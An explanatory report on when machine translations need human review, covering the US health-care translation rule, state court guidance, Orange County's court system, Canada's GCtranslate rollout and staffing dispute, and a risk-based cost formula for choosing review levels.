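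Suppose 20 of 100 translated discharge sheets each contain one serious error, and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors. Seven sheets will still contain one. A second reviewer with the same success rate would reduce that to two or three (20 × 0.35² = 2.45) if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because both reviewers are likely to miss errors in sentences that read smoothly.

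Fluent output makes reviewing harder because nothing in it prompts the reviewer to check the source. A sensible precaution is to read each source sentence and note its conditions before looking at the translation.

### The US rule for health care

US law requires a human review of much of what hospitals translate by machine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201) sets out the requirement in paragraph (c)(3). A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

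- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care. A consent form is an example.
- Accuracy is essential, as with the dose of a medicine.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language, as in instructions for looking after a feeding tube.

A discharge sheet will often meet all three of the rule's conditions. The health lawyer Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, thinks many healthcare documents meet at least one. The rule covers programs that HHS runs and health providers that receive federal funds, including most hospitals.

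The 2024 version of the HHS rule does not require human review of every machine translation. According to Nguyen, HHS declined a request to require this when it was writing the rule. It also chose not to make hospitals tell patients when they use machine translation. The review requirement applies only to translation, so it does not cover an AI summary in English that a hospital gives to an English-speaking patient.

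The rule gives no deadline for the review. In its letter of December 5, 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights accepted that the review may have to wait in an emergency, such as when an ambulance worker must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. A qualified translator must then check the machine translation "as soon as practicable". An ordinary discharge on a Saturday evening, when no translator is at work, probably doesn't count as an emergency. Even where a late review is allowed, it helps the patient only if someone calls them to correct any mistakes.

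For translations that don't need a review, the office wants hospitals to warn patients that the text may contain errors. This goes further than the rule, and the letter is guidance that does not bind the public.

The 2024 rule took effect on July 5, 2024, and the letter gave hospitals until July 5, 2025, to meet the language requirements in full. Courts have blocked some parts of the rule. The HHS office acknowledged this in a footnote but still treated the language requirements as binding. Paragraph (c)(3) was in force as of July 20, 2026.

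It is less clear how strictly HHS enforces the rule. Patients can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, whose director must give substantial weight to how important the particular communication was to the patient. As of December 2026, no penalty for an unreviewed machine translation appears to be public. A hospital that ignores the rule may therefore face a greater risk from a lawsuit over an injured patient than from HHS.

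Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen describes a Texas law that requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care, and a California law that requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. Another California bill, pending in the state Senate in May 2026, would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of "translation". Disclaimers are easy to add, but they leave the checking to patients who can't read the original.

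### Advice for state courts

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises US state courts, has taken a less prescriptive approach. *AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025) reports on a webinar that the NCSC held with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Grace Spulak, who leads the NCSC's work on guidance for AI translation, recommended that any court using AI translation adopt a policy explaining what it translates, what limits apply and how people review the results. She also recommended that courts collect feedback from staff and the public.

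Florencia Russ, a certified translator who runs a translation company, went further at the same event and argued that a person must read and post-edit a translation before anyone uses it in a legal context. Russ also wanted courts to disclose the use of AI, for example with a watermark or a spoken statement.

The health rule is legally binding and clearer about when human review is required. The NCSC's advice to courts is not binding, but it covers more of the process, including disclosure and feedback.

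The Superior Court in Orange County, California, built a translation system on Microsoft Azure and trained it on court terms. The court started with low-risk material such as educational leaflets and video scripts. Certified translators who have signed confidentiality agreements review and score every translation, and the court adds a disclaimer to the documents.

| Reviewers' verdict | Spanish | Vietnamese |
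|---|---|---|
| Usable without changes | 80% | 57% |
| Needed minor corrections | 17% | 39% |
| Contained major errors | 3% | 4% |

Vietnamese translations needed corrections about twice as often as Spanish ones, but major errors were nearly as rare in Vietnamese as in Spanish. If these figures are reliable, the language affects reviewers' workload more than the danger of skipping a review. However, Runyon does not report how many translations the figures cover, and the material was easy to translate. The court plans to use the system later for juvenile reports, which typically run to more than 100 pages. Translations of these reports are likely to contain more errors, and the errors are likely to do more harm.

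The court reports that it spends less on translation and gets results much faster, even with a full review. Speed matters in courts because, as Russ pointed out, a shortage of translators and interpreters can postpone hearings and leave people waiting with their cases unresolved.

### Canada's GCtranslate

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and its Translation Bureau started building an AI translation tool in 2025. According to The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, the bureau was alarmed that public servants were using free online services for potentially sensitive texts.

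The bureau launched the tool, GCtranslate, within its parent department on June 10, 2025. About 800 people there used it each day, translating an average of one million words. Five more departments and agencies joined that September. The tool was trained on the bureau's archive of professional translations, but it still made mistakes. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a set of training slides, gives the example of "bin" translated as *poubelle*, a rubbish bin.

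The Government of Canada began rolling out GCtranslate across government on April 30, 2026. Its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, issued in May, makes the tool the default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review high-impact translations, such as texts for the public or ministers. For other translations, the notice strongly recommends a review but does not require one.

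Canadian ministers announced the government-wide deployment of GCtranslate on June 18, 2026 (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). By then the tool had translated more than 300 million words, and the roll-out is due to continue until March 2027.

Meanwhile, the bureau plans to eliminate 339 posts, about a quarter of its staff, over five years by not replacing some of the people who retire or resign. The cuts are in its business plan for 2025 to 2030, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026).

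The plan had already drawn criticism in 2025. Translation professors warned in *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines?* (2025) that AI can invent content in ways that are hard to detect and that it performs worse on specialized texts. Their letter appeared on the website of the translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (ACEP in French). Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* gives the union's estimate that 339 workers would lose their jobs, although attrition need not involve dismissing anyone. Even without dismissals, attrition leaves fewer people to review translations.

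The government attributes the cuts to falling demand as departments turn to free internet tools or buy their own AI. A spokesperson told The Canadian Press that the final number of cuts could change with demand and that the posts being cut include administrators and managers as well as translators. The bureau promises to keep enough staff for high-quality work.

On November 3, 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. The story appears to come from the public broadcaster Radio-Canada, which also reported on the tool's errors. Semah's *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques* (2026) cites the Radio-Canada report as an example of the gap between the promises made for AI and translators' daily experience.

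A tool that translates a million words a day can make many errors even if its error rate is low. One serious error in every 10,000 words would add up to 100 a day. It matters more whether anyone corrected the errors before people relied on the texts, and the government and the union disagree about that.

According to Semah, the 2026 federal budget states that a person revises every text from GCtranslate before use. But Vachon (2026) reported in *Fédéral* on December 7 that the union says more and more AI translations go unreviewed. Antoine Hersberger, the union's vice-president for translators, said the tool has become an excuse for lower quality, because clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within days.

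The two accounts may be based on different ideas of review. According to the budget, GCtranslate has translated more than 400 million words since June 2025. If a professional could post-edit 5,000 words a day, checking them all would have taken 80,000 working days, or the work of roughly 250 people full time since the launch. The union represents about 800 translators, interpreters and terminologists, who have other work to do, so professional translators probably didn't check everything. According to the training slides, users should review the output carefully themselves, so the budget's "revision" may often mean that the employee who requested the translation read it over. An employee with weak French could easily miss a mistake in a translation that reads fluently.

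Neither the government nor the union appears to have published how many translations a professional checked. That number would be more useful than either side's assurances, because the government has an interest in defending its savings and the union in defending its members' jobs.

The union says more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so poor translations would mostly affect French speakers. It warns of a "two-tier system". Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, accepts that AI can be useful but wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors.

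### Matching the review to the risk

Reviewing every internal email would waste translators' time, and reviewing no court orders would be reckless. A review is worth its cost if:

p × c × H > R + D

p is the probability of a serious error, c is the share of such errors the reviewer catches, H is the cost of the harm, R is the cost of the review and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose 3% of translations contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 65% of those errors, and the review costs $50 and causes no harmful delay. The review is then worthwhile if a serious error would cost more than about $2,600 ($50 ÷ (0.03 × 0.65)). A mistake that leads a tenant to give up their home easily costs more than that, but the wrong room number in a meeting invitation doesn't. Nobody can put an exact price on a missed dose, so the formula is mainly useful for identifying texts that are far above or below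 the threshold.

The Canadian training slides suggest asking whether an error could damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or legal proceedings, endanger health or safety, or violate the Official Languages Act. The Government of Canada's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* gives the public a similar set of questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, it recommends asking a professional to review the translation, or even to translate the whole text.

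Applied to the documents discussed here, these tests suggest roughly the following levels.

| Text | Review before use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, consent forms, court orders, contracts, legislation | A qualified translator compares every sentence with the source. | One error can cost someone their health, home or legal case. |
| General leaflets and video scripts without personal instructions | A translator checks a random sample, plus every deadline, amount and phone number. | Most errors cause confusion, not harm. |
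| Internal emails, meeting invitations, personal notes | None, but a label identifies the text as a machine translation. | The reader can ask the sender. |

The middle level is more lenient than current practice. Canada requires professional review of public-facing texts, and Orange County's translators check even leaflets. An organization should start with full review and switch to reviewing samples only after its own results justify it.

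A sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If 3% of translations contain a major error, a random sample of 20 has a 54% chance of including none of those translations (0.97²⁰). With a sample of 100, the chance falls to about 5%. Even a sample with no major errors shows only that they are probably rare in the batch. Any unchecked translation could still contain one, so sampling is a poor way to approve discharge sheets.

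The best argument against a full review in hospitals is that a patient may go home before the translator finishes, with no instructions they can read. Hospitals can often shorten the wait without dropping the review. Doctors in the Seattle study built nearly all their discharge instructions from templates. A translator could check each template once in advance, then review only what the doctor adds for a particular patient while an interpreter explains the instructions before the patient leaves.

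Post-editing also saves no time when the machine's output is as poor as the Somali translations in Seattle. A translator who has to repair nearly every section would probably do better to translate the English from scratch.

The type of document is only a rough guide to its risk. The Canadian slides list minutes of internal meetings among the texts suitable for AI translation, which is reasonable when the meeting is about a routine matter such as office furniture. But if the minutes record why a manager decided to dismiss someone, they may become evidence in a legal dispute, and a translator should check them before anyone relies on the French translation.
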